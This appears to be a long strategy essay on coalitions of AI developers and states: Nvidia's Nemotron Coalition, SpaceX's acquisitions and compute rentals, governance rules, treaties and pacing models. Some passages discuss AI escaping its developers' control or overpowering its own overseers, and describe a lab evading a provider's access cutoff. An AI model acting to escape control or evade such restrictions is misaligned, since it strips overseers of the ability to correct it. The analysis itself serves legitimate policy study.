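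A full merger of large trailing developers would need approval from competition authorities, and a review can take a year or more. Companies have found a way to partly avoid this. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller laboratory, and paid to license its models without buying the company. Britain's competition authority decided that the deal still counted as a merger, but cleared it. A government that wanted a national coalition could change the law, as Congress did for research ventures.

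### Nvidia's coalition of smaller laboratories

The nearest thing to a coalition of trailing AI developers is the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia launched in March 2026 and named after its own family of models. NVIDIA (2026) listed eight founding members and what it expected from each.

| Member | Business | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | French model developer | Builds the first base model with Nvidia |
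| Black Forest Labs | Image and video models | Skills in combining text, images and video |
| Cursor | AI tool for programmers | Requirements and test data from real use |
| LangChain | Software for building AI agents | Tool use and long tasks |
| Perplexity | AI search engine | Experience in building high-performing systems |
| Reflection AI | Open models | Work on dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | Indian model developer | Indian languages and speech |
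| Thinking Machines Lab | Models and tools for adapting them | Data |

Nvidia provides the computers, and anyone will be able to download the resulting model. Kari Briski, who runs Nvidia's work on generative AI software, said in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia expands open AI model portfolio and enlists partners for frontier development* (2026) that the reason to join is that most organisations can't afford to build a frontier model alone. The members keep their own models and products.

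The members' obligations are light. Nvidia announced that they "may contribute" expertise, and it adds in *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page about its models, that the list of contributions is not binding. If a coalition requires a commitment from its members, this alliance barely counts as one.

The coalition has also been slow. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) reports that in August, people working on Nemotron 4, the family that will be based on the coalition's first model, thought it could be ready by late autumn. On 1 December NVIDIA announced that the first member of the family, Nemotron 4 Super, would appear in early 2027. The coalition will then have taken more than nine months to release its first model. By the square-root rule, the four big developers trailing OpenAI could close a six-month lead in about that time if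 they pooled everything at once.

Nvidia has also released other models, most of them from its previous generation. The largest, Nemotron 3 Ultra, came out in June with about 550 billion parameters. Nvidia reports that it solved between 65% and 70% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, depending on the program used to run the model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had scored 72.7% in May 2025. The two companies didn't test their models in exactly the same way, but on this measure Ultra was about a year behind the frontier when it came out. Nvidia has since added smaller models, including Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in August. *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* (Dotson, 2026) reported other small models in October.

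Nemotron 4 may do better. Its largest version should have at least a trillion parameters, and Nvidia promises that Nemotron 4 Super will combine frontier accuracy with up to five times the speed. But Nvidia promotes the Nemotron models mainly as cheap to run. An AI agent may call a model thousands of times per job, and most of those calls are routine, so customers may prefer a fast model to the most capable one. BNN Bloomberg reports that Nvidia is targeting the best open models, not the closed ones of Anthropic and OpenAI.

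Nvidia also has no reason to want those companies to fail, because they are among the biggest users of its chips. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Its position in the coalition resembles Google's in the Open Handset Alliance. Nvidia pays for most of the work because free models create demand for its hardware. Olson thought this kind of private benefit would lead a large member to contribute even if others didn't.

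### Members that join and members that are bought

One founding member of the coalition lost its independence within five months. On 14 August 2026 SpaceX, which owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, completed its purchase of Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that SpaceX paid entirely in its own shares and that Anysphere is now a wholly owned subsidiary.

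Cursor expected to gain computing power from its sale to SpaceX. In a statement quoted by Sunil (2026) in *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*, Cursor looked forward to using "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" to build stronger models. Nvidia's coalition gave Cursor a share in a common model, trained on Nvidia's machines, that its competitors could also download. SpaceX offered Cursor a fleet of GPUs to build its own models. The coalition had nothing comparable to offer, and it could not have stopped the sale because membership was not binding.

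Cursor may still be a member. An undated NVIDIA membership list still includes it, along with four additions: H Company, Nous Research, Prime Intellect and the South Korean company Naver's cloud business. In December, 凤凰网's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026) named six partners in Nemotron 4. Only two, Mistral and Perplexity, were founding members. The others were the data company Databricks and three security companies, CrowdStrike, ReversingLabs and Veracode. That list may be incomplete, so it doesn't prove that the other founders have stopped contributing.

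The newcomers suggest that the coalition is expanding beyond frontier AI developers. A security company can supply good test cases and will probably use the finished model, but it doesn't bring a frontier research programme. Nvidia can keep adding such members because anyone can copy the model they share, so they have no exclusive benefit to divide.

### Renting computers to stronger rivals

SpaceX has also helped two competitors that are ahead of it. In May 2026 it agreed to rent computers to Anthropic, and in June it made a similar agreement with Google.

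| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1.25 billion a month | $920 million a month |
| Capacity | Most or all of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2 | About 110,000 Nvidia chips |
| Commitment | Six months at first | October 2026 to June 2029, but either side can leave early |

The terms come from 董, in *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单*, and from Epoch AI, which adds the share of Colossus 2. Together the two contracts would bring in about $26 billion a year. Morales (2026), in *Google signs $920M monthly compute deal with SpaceX*, expected SpaceX's data centres to earn more in a year than its rockets, Starlink satellites and AI business together brought in during 2025. By late November, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, the rentals provided more than half of SpaceX's income. Elon Musk,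 SpaceX's chief executive, had warned that the company might earn more by renting out computers than by developing AI, or, in the words of the headline, "sell compute because we can't compete".

SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic noticeably weakens any future coalition against Anthropic. Colossus 1 has the capacity of about 300,000 H100s, roughly half of what SpaceX's AI business had at the end of 2025. On the figures for that date, the other four large developers together had 4.1 times Anthropic's computing power. If Colossus 1 moves from their side to Anthropic's, the ratio falls to 3.1. By the square-root rule, they would then need about eight months, instead of six, to close a six-month lead.

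Renting chips to Google may still have been a sensible choice for SpaceX. Google pays about $8,400 a month for each chip, and SpaceX gets the money whether or not its own AI succeeds. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice its capacity at the end of 2025. Christiano predicted this kind of behaviour when he argued that a project that trades can afford more computers than one that hoards. A trailing project that rents out old machines and buys new ones might end up closer to the leader if it can hire the researchers to use them. 董 reports that SpaceX's laboratory has been losing important staff.

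Renting also avoids the commitment problem, because the leader pays every month and the supplier doesn't have to trust a promise about how the leader will behave after it has won. After the end of 2026, either Google or SpaceX can cancel their contract with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX came to fear a customer, it could block that customer in a small way by withdrawing the computers, without anyone else's agreement. Google has so many chips of its own that the loss would hardly affect it for long, but Anthropic would find Colossus 1 harder to replace.

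Citing The Information, 董 reports that before the deal, SpaceX's laboratory had trained its own coding models on Claude's answers for months. Anthropic cut off the laboratory's access in January, but some of the laboratory's engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and then through an intermediary, as late as mid-May. By then Anthropic had agreed to become SpaceX's customer. A trailing developer can thus copy the leader and sell to it in the same month, without allies.

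### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI made the only formal promise by a leading developer to combine with a competitor, and it promised to join a project that was ahead of it. In its 2018 charter, reproduced in ETO AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, OpenAI warned that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most work, could become a race without time for safety. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

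In alliance theory, this is called bandwagoning. It might have made development safer, because a leader that no longer feared its nearest competitor could have slowed down. It would also have made a DSA more likely. For example, if OpenAI had let Anthropic use its computers at the end of 2025, the two together would have had 48% of the computing capacity of the five largest developers.

The clause was also easy to avoid. OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival shared its values and how likely the rival was to succeed. No other laboratory made a matching promise, and nobody outside OpenAI had an obvious way to enforce this one. OpenAI's investors and staff would have lost a great deal if it had stopped competing, and more as the company grew.

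OpenAI's new statement of principles, published in April 2026, leaves out the promise to step aside for another project and instead acknowledges that OpenAI has become a much larger force in the world (Euronews, 2026). In June, OpenAI (2026) said that the five new principles guide its work. The omission does not formally revoke the promise, but a competitor would be unwise to rely on it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose common safety standards but also defend competition, which they think drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

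### The commonest pattern

So far, AI developers have most often traded with the leaders. Google competes with Anthropic and also rents it chips. Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models and also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Apple, which fell behind in AI, agreed in January 2026 to base the next version of its assistant, Siri, on Google's models. Each of these companies benefits immediately, without having to agree with a group of competitors about who will be in charge.

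Absorption into a larger company is probably the next most common arrangement. The largest example is SpaceX's takeover of xAI in February 2026, which valued xAI at about $250 billion, although Musk already controlled both companies. SpaceX bought Cursor six months later. Google hired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 in a deal much like Microsoft's with Inflection. Groups with a sponsor are rarer. Nvidia's is one, and another is the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta started in 2023 to promote open AI, but its members don't pool their frontier research either.

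No group of large trailing developers is publicly known to have combined its computers and unpublished methods to overtake a leader. This isn't strong evidence that they never would, because most have had little reason to think that a leader was close to a DSA. Airbus shows that companies of similar size can do it when governments pay and there is plenty of time. But joining a coalition can be expensive for a company that trades with the firms it opposes. If SpaceX joined one against Anthropic and Google today, it would have to risk more than half of its income before the coalition had produced anything.

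## Whether a coalition could hold the advantage, or only block it

Suppose a group of trailing projects got past all these obstacles, pooled its work and built AI far ahead of everyone else's. The resulting DSA would not necessarily belong to the whole group. If one member ran the system and could use it without asking the others, that member would have the DSA, and the others would have to rely on its promises.

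### What joint possession requires

A coalition holds a decisive strategic advantage only if its members can use it together and none of them can use it alone. The people who operate the system must take orders from the whole membership. The members must share custody of the models, because an operator with the only copy can ignore orders. The members also need a rule for making decisions, including decisions that some of them dislike. And no member can be strong enough to dominate the world without the others.

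Suppose a DSA takes three times the strength of everyone else combined, and three allies have 80% of the world's strength. If their shares are 30%, 30% and 20%, no two of them have enough, since even the strongest pair has only 60% against 40%, so the three have a DSA only while they stay together. If their shares are 76%, 2% and 2%, the largest has a DSA by itself, with 76% against 24%.

Allies that build one joint AI system can't rely on this arithmetic, since most of their strength may come from the system itself. Who has custody of the system then matters more than what each ally contributed. In July 1945, for example, Britain consented to the use of the atomic bomb, as the Quebec Agreement required, but it could not have enforced a refusal because the bombs and aircraft were American.

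### Three ways to decide

Suppose a coalition of five learns that an outside project will match its AI in 30 days. The coalition would need 10 days to disable the project, so it has 20 days to decide. The table shows the chance that it acts in time under three arrangements, assuming the members decide independently.

| Chance that each member approves in time | Every member has a veto | A central body decides by majority | One leading state decides |
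|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 99% | 90% |
| 70% | 17% | 84% | 70% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 50% |

If every member has a veto, the coalition remains a coalition but often fails to act, and the outside project needs to win over only one member to block it. In Poland, for example, from 1652 a single deputy could end a session of parliament and void everything it had passed. Neighbouring powers paid deputies to do so, which helped keep the Polish army small. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria took the whole country.

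The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when the members disagree. If the AI stays off until all five approve its use, any member can block misuse, but if it keeps running until all five agree to stop it, any member can block a shutdown. The members could require unanimity to use the system against outsiders but let any one of them switch it off. That would protect them from one another, though not from a rival that was catching up.

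A central body that decides by majority is more likely to act than a single state when most members lean towards acting, because one hesitant government can't block it. But three of the five members could turn the system against the other two. The body's own staff might even ignore all five, since AI that can defeat the rest of the world can probably defeat the members too. The result would be a singleton with the central body at the top. The members could guard against this by dividing the keys to the system among themselves, but the body would then lose some of the speed they created it for.

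Letting one state lead saves the days that five governments would spend negotiating, a delay the table leaves out. That state would also have the DSA to itself. It could consult its allies and share the benefits with them, but a later government could stop doing either, as Congress did when it shut Britain out of atomic research in 1946. The group remains a coalition only as long as the leader needs something its allies can withhold.

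The members could combine these arrangements by letting a central body repel attacks immediately while requiring four of the five to approve any attack by the coalition. However, a strike on a project that is about to overtake the coalition could count as defense or attack, so whoever interprets the rule would make the most important decisions.

### A coalition of democracies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for an American-led coalition in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the 20-to-30-year technological lead that the United States and its partners had over Iraq in 1991. The US-led forces lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expected superintelligence to overcome even nuclear deterrence.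 The Iraq comparison is weaker on that point, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the victors left its government in power.

Aschenbrenner wanted the democracies to be about two years ahead, mainly for safety. A coalition with that lead could spend six months checking that its AI was under control, but with a two-month lead it could not spare the time. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. If they accepted limits on dangerous AI, the United States would leave their internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation system, which offers countries help with civilian nuclear power if they agree not to build nuclear weapons.

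Amodei's "entente" of democracies has a similar aim. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports that he hoped military superiority would lead to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal.

In Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States leads and enforces safety rules on the rest of the world, so it would hold the DSA while its allies supplied support and legitimacy. The plan also offers China a promise of non-interference, which creates a commitment problem because a country with complete dominance could break that promise. Aschenbrenner replied that adversaries who knew they had lost would have no better option. But an adversary that foresees this has good reason to attack before it has lost. He accepted that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", at least initially.

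### War, loss of control and concentrated power

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions but argue that they count against racing, because they imply that a country that races has to get past three dangers in turn. With an 80% chance of surviving each, it would have only about an even chance of surviving all three.

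The earliest danger is war. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent may attack data centres while it still can. They argue that the leader could avoid this risk in only three ways. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no need to race against it. The leader might keep its project secret, which would be very hard at the necessary scale. Or the rival might think it could win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. The last point is a problem for Aschenbrenner, because the large lead he wanted for safety would be the most likely to provoke an attack.

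A country that avoids war could still lose control of its AI. The AI would probably have to improve very fast to outclass every army and every other AI system, so its developers might have no time to find new ways to control it. If they did keep control, the few people in charge would have an advantage over their own country as well as foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier.

Aschenbrenner replies that a close race would be worse and a treaty would not last. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could reduce their nuclear arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones made little difference. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that cheats could win outright. He relies on American constitutional checks to prevent the abuse of power. Shared custody among allies would be a better safeguard, since no government could then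 use the system alone, but it would give the United States less speed and control than he wants.

The disagreement depends largely on how much a country would gain by racing alone. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each of two states gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. They call this a trust dilemma, because each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. If p is the chance that the other holds back, a state should do the same when

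10p > 2p + (1 − p),

that is, when p is above one in nine. Inspections could be far from perfect and still provide that much confidence. But if racing alone is worth 9, p has to be above one half, and if it is worth more than 10, a state should race whatever it expects the other to do. Someone who thinks a controlled superintelligence would make a country permanently secure will choose a high number. Someone who expects war or a loss of control will choose a low one.

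Katzke and Futerman also expected that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. That looks harder now, because the leading companies use the same chips to serve customers and to do research.

### Sabotage instead of alliance

Rivals of an American-led coalition might act against it without waiting for a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would respond if the United States built a superintelligence in a desert compound visible to satellites. They describe escalating responses: spying, covert interference with training, open cyberattacks on power and cooling, missile strikes on data centres and, finally, threats against other targets. Building the data centres underground would take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

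Sabotage avoids most of the problems of an alliance. The saboteurs have no prize to divide and no joint system to guard, and only one of them needs to succeed. If three rivals each had an independent 40% chance of stopping a project, at least one would succeed 78% of the time.

That calculation assumes all three try. Each would prefer that another risk retaliation, a situation the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose every country gains equally from sabotage, but the one that carries it out also loses half that amount. If the countries can't coordinate and all reason alike, the chance that nobody acts is 25% with two countries, 42% with five and 46% with ten. A pact that assigned the task, or bound everyone to share the consequences, would therefore still help.

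Saboteurs must also know what to attack, which is hard if a developer can train a frontier model at a single site alongside other work. If governments mistook a commercial project for a bid for dominance, they could start a needless war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a joint off-switch and inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules.

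Allies could also threaten one another with sabotage. A member that kept the ability to disable its coalition's main data centre would have some protection against a host that tried to seize the system, but its partners might not want to share a data centre with it.

### Allies without a vote

In June 2026, the US cut off foreign access to Mythos and Fable, which showed several American allies how little say they had. According to Winter-Levy, the order came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries.

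These countries were customers, not members of a coalition that governed the models. Still, a coalition of democracies would have to recruit American allies, and those allies learned that one government could withdraw their access without asking them. The government later restored it, but the allies gained no control over whether it would be withdrawn again. Winter-Levy expects tighter restrictions if AI progress accelerates and the best systems become hard to copy.

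An ally could ask for its own copy of the model, on computers in its own territory. That would protect the ally much better than a promise of access, but each copy would give spies another place to steal the model from. The ally's copy would also become obsolete if the leader stopped sending new versions.

### Pooling resources or holding a chokepoint

Some governments think middle powers should combine to build their own frontier models. These countries would start far behind the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic.

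At the end of 2025, that campus had about 27% of the computing capacity that OpenAI used. By the square-root rule, a project with that much capacity would move about half as fast as OpenAI, so it would fall further behind each month. It could catch up only if its members built computing capacity much faster than the leader or found better methods.

Building fast is hard in some of these countries. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay costs an American data centre of 100 megawatts more than $500 million over its life, and they rank Germany last for competitiveness because projects there take longest. A coalition would do better to build in Finland or Canada, but the other members would then be paying for computers they did not control. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy favour a broader coalition of democracies that pools sites, power, capital and supply chains. Such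 a coalition could build much more, but if it included the United States, it would do little to reduce the allies' dependence on that country.

A shared model could be useful even if it never caught up with the frontier. The US government could not switch it off, and the members would keep a trained team, as Britain did after 1946. But it would have to improve on the best open-weight models, which are less than a year behind the frontier in some fields. A middle-power project that was a year behind would add little except a fallback if open releases ended.

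Winter-Levy sees more promise in chokepoints, points in a supply chain where one country or company is hard to replace. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips. South Korea has no major publicly known AI data centre, but its companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Netherlands and South Korea can each use their position without forming an alliance. Winter-Levy argues that such positions are valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers the most.

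In 2025, China's limits on exports of rare-earth metals helped it obtain a truce in its trade dispute with the United States. A smaller country might find it harder to use a chokepoint this way. ASML's machines contain American parts, which the United States could withhold in retaliation, and many of the smaller countries that control chokepoints rely on American troops. Chokepoints also work slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's machines today, the leader's existing chips would keep running, and the shortage of new ones might begin only after a fast takeoff was over.

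For most middle powers, a chokepoint is still the better investment, because it provides leverage now and costs much less than a frontier project. It can secure access or delay a leader, but it can't produce a DSA. Several countries could form a blocking coalition by agreeing to support any member under American pressure, which is more plausible than building a shared laboratory.

### An agreement led by the United States and China

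The most ambitious plan for a blocking coalition includes the two strongest powers, the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. An executive council would govern the treaty, at first with only those two countries as members. Other powerful countries could join the council later, and as many countries as possible would join the treaty.

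The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and that limit. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations and Kaplan's ceiling of 10^26 for most of the 2026 Claude models is a hundred times as high. The treaty would also prohibit keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. At a fifth of their rated peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

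Limits on training would not be enough, because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this requirement falls threefold each year. At that rate, in about four years a run at the limit would match a run of 10^26 operations today. At the sixfold rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it would take about two and a half years. The treaty would therefore ban some research too, and governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and spying. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so Scher and colleagues think monitoring them is feasible.

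If a country refused to comply, the others could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt its project by other means, so sabotage would become a way to enforce the treaty. This partly answers Aschenbrenner's objection that a country could win by cheating. It also partly answers Hendrycks and colleagues, who dismissed a voluntary halt because armies want the most dangerous capabilities. But the treaty would leave the world's AI chips in existence, so a country that openly abandoned it might build a superintelligence before anyone could respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the time that country would need to a decade or more, at a far greater cost.

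The coalition would have to be almost universal. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps two years before someone else did. A council that could stop everyone would have one of the powers of a singleton, at least over AI. Its power would still be limited, because its members would remain rivals in everything else and no member could use a joint superintelligence against another.

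Scher and colleagues acknowledged that no government was ready to sign. Political support for slower development has grown since then. In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier", so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis soon agreed. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies have also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this.

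### When rivals would slow down by themselves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

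Let λ be the risk that comes with racing, as an average rate of disaster. The outcome depends on how λ compares with two thresholds:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

The term 1 − g is the extra speed a company gains by racing instead of keeping level with safety. If both companies race, each company's profits grow at the net rate α − β per unit of progress. When λ is below the lower threshold, this growth is worth the danger, and the companies can't sustain pacing. A company that expects its rival to race anyway compares the danger with α, the full effect of its own progress on its profits. When λ is above the upper threshold, such a company would still rather slow down for a while, so pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

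When λ is between the thresholds, either pacing or racing can last. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each and racing together is worth 0.34. Both prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. This is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma again, with companies in place of states. If faster safety research raises g to 0.8 and λ stays the same, the thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and constant racing is no longer stable.

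Pacing can also shrink a lead. If the leader's capabilities are level with safety research, it advances only as fast as that research, while the follower races until it catches up. This closes the gap that might have become a decisive strategic advantage, without the two companies pooling chips or results. However, a leader whose capabilities are already far ahead of safety research may prefer to keep racing, so the companies need to start pacing early.

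Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a company sees its rival's new capabilities only after a delay. During the delay, a company that cheats can race unobserved, and it keeps the lead it gains even if its rival then races too. With the numbers above and a constant risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is at most about 0.6 units of time, or seven months if a unit is a year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, such as METR's, could shorten the delay. Above the upper threshold, pacing can survive any delay.

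The model is less reassuring about a DSA, because in it no company ever wins outright and one that falls behind can always race to punish a company that cheats. If a few months of secret progress were enough for a company to disable every rival, none could punish it for cheating, and only fear of disaster would deter it.

### A standards body without a state

The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could reduce secrecy, but it would not limit their speed. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to a proposal by Hassabis. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began talks before Amodei publicly called on companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The three hope to launch the body by early 2027, probably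 as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They have modelled the body on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, but have not said what enforcement powers it would have.

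FINRA is effective because the law requires most brokers to belong to it, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. A developer that left a purely voluntary AI body could keep training. The planned body would have even less power over Chinese developers, and if the three leaders privately agreed to slow down, a court might treat them as a cartel. The body's auditors could still make secret racing less attractive if they could inspect unreleased models and tell the other members what they found, because those members would learn about the racing sooner.

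### Why blocking is easier

A coalition that wants a decisive strategic advantage has to agree on how to use it and who will control the AI system. Members of a blocking coalition only need to agree that nobody else should dominate them. Each member can also keep its own computers and researchers, so it doesn't have to trust another member to host them.

Blocking is harder than winning in one respect, because it has to keep working. If an agreement has a 95% chance of surviving each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty. A coalition trying to win might need to hold together for only a year or two. Restraint is also difficult to observe, and as methods improve, smaller projects become dangerous.

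A coalition that gained a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) would have to keep joint control of the system for as long as the system could dominate the world, and one successful theft or coup would end that control. One former partner would then have the DSA, and the others would have no means of taking it back. By contrast, when a blocking agreement fails, the race resumes, and the other projects may still have time to respond with their own computers and researchers.
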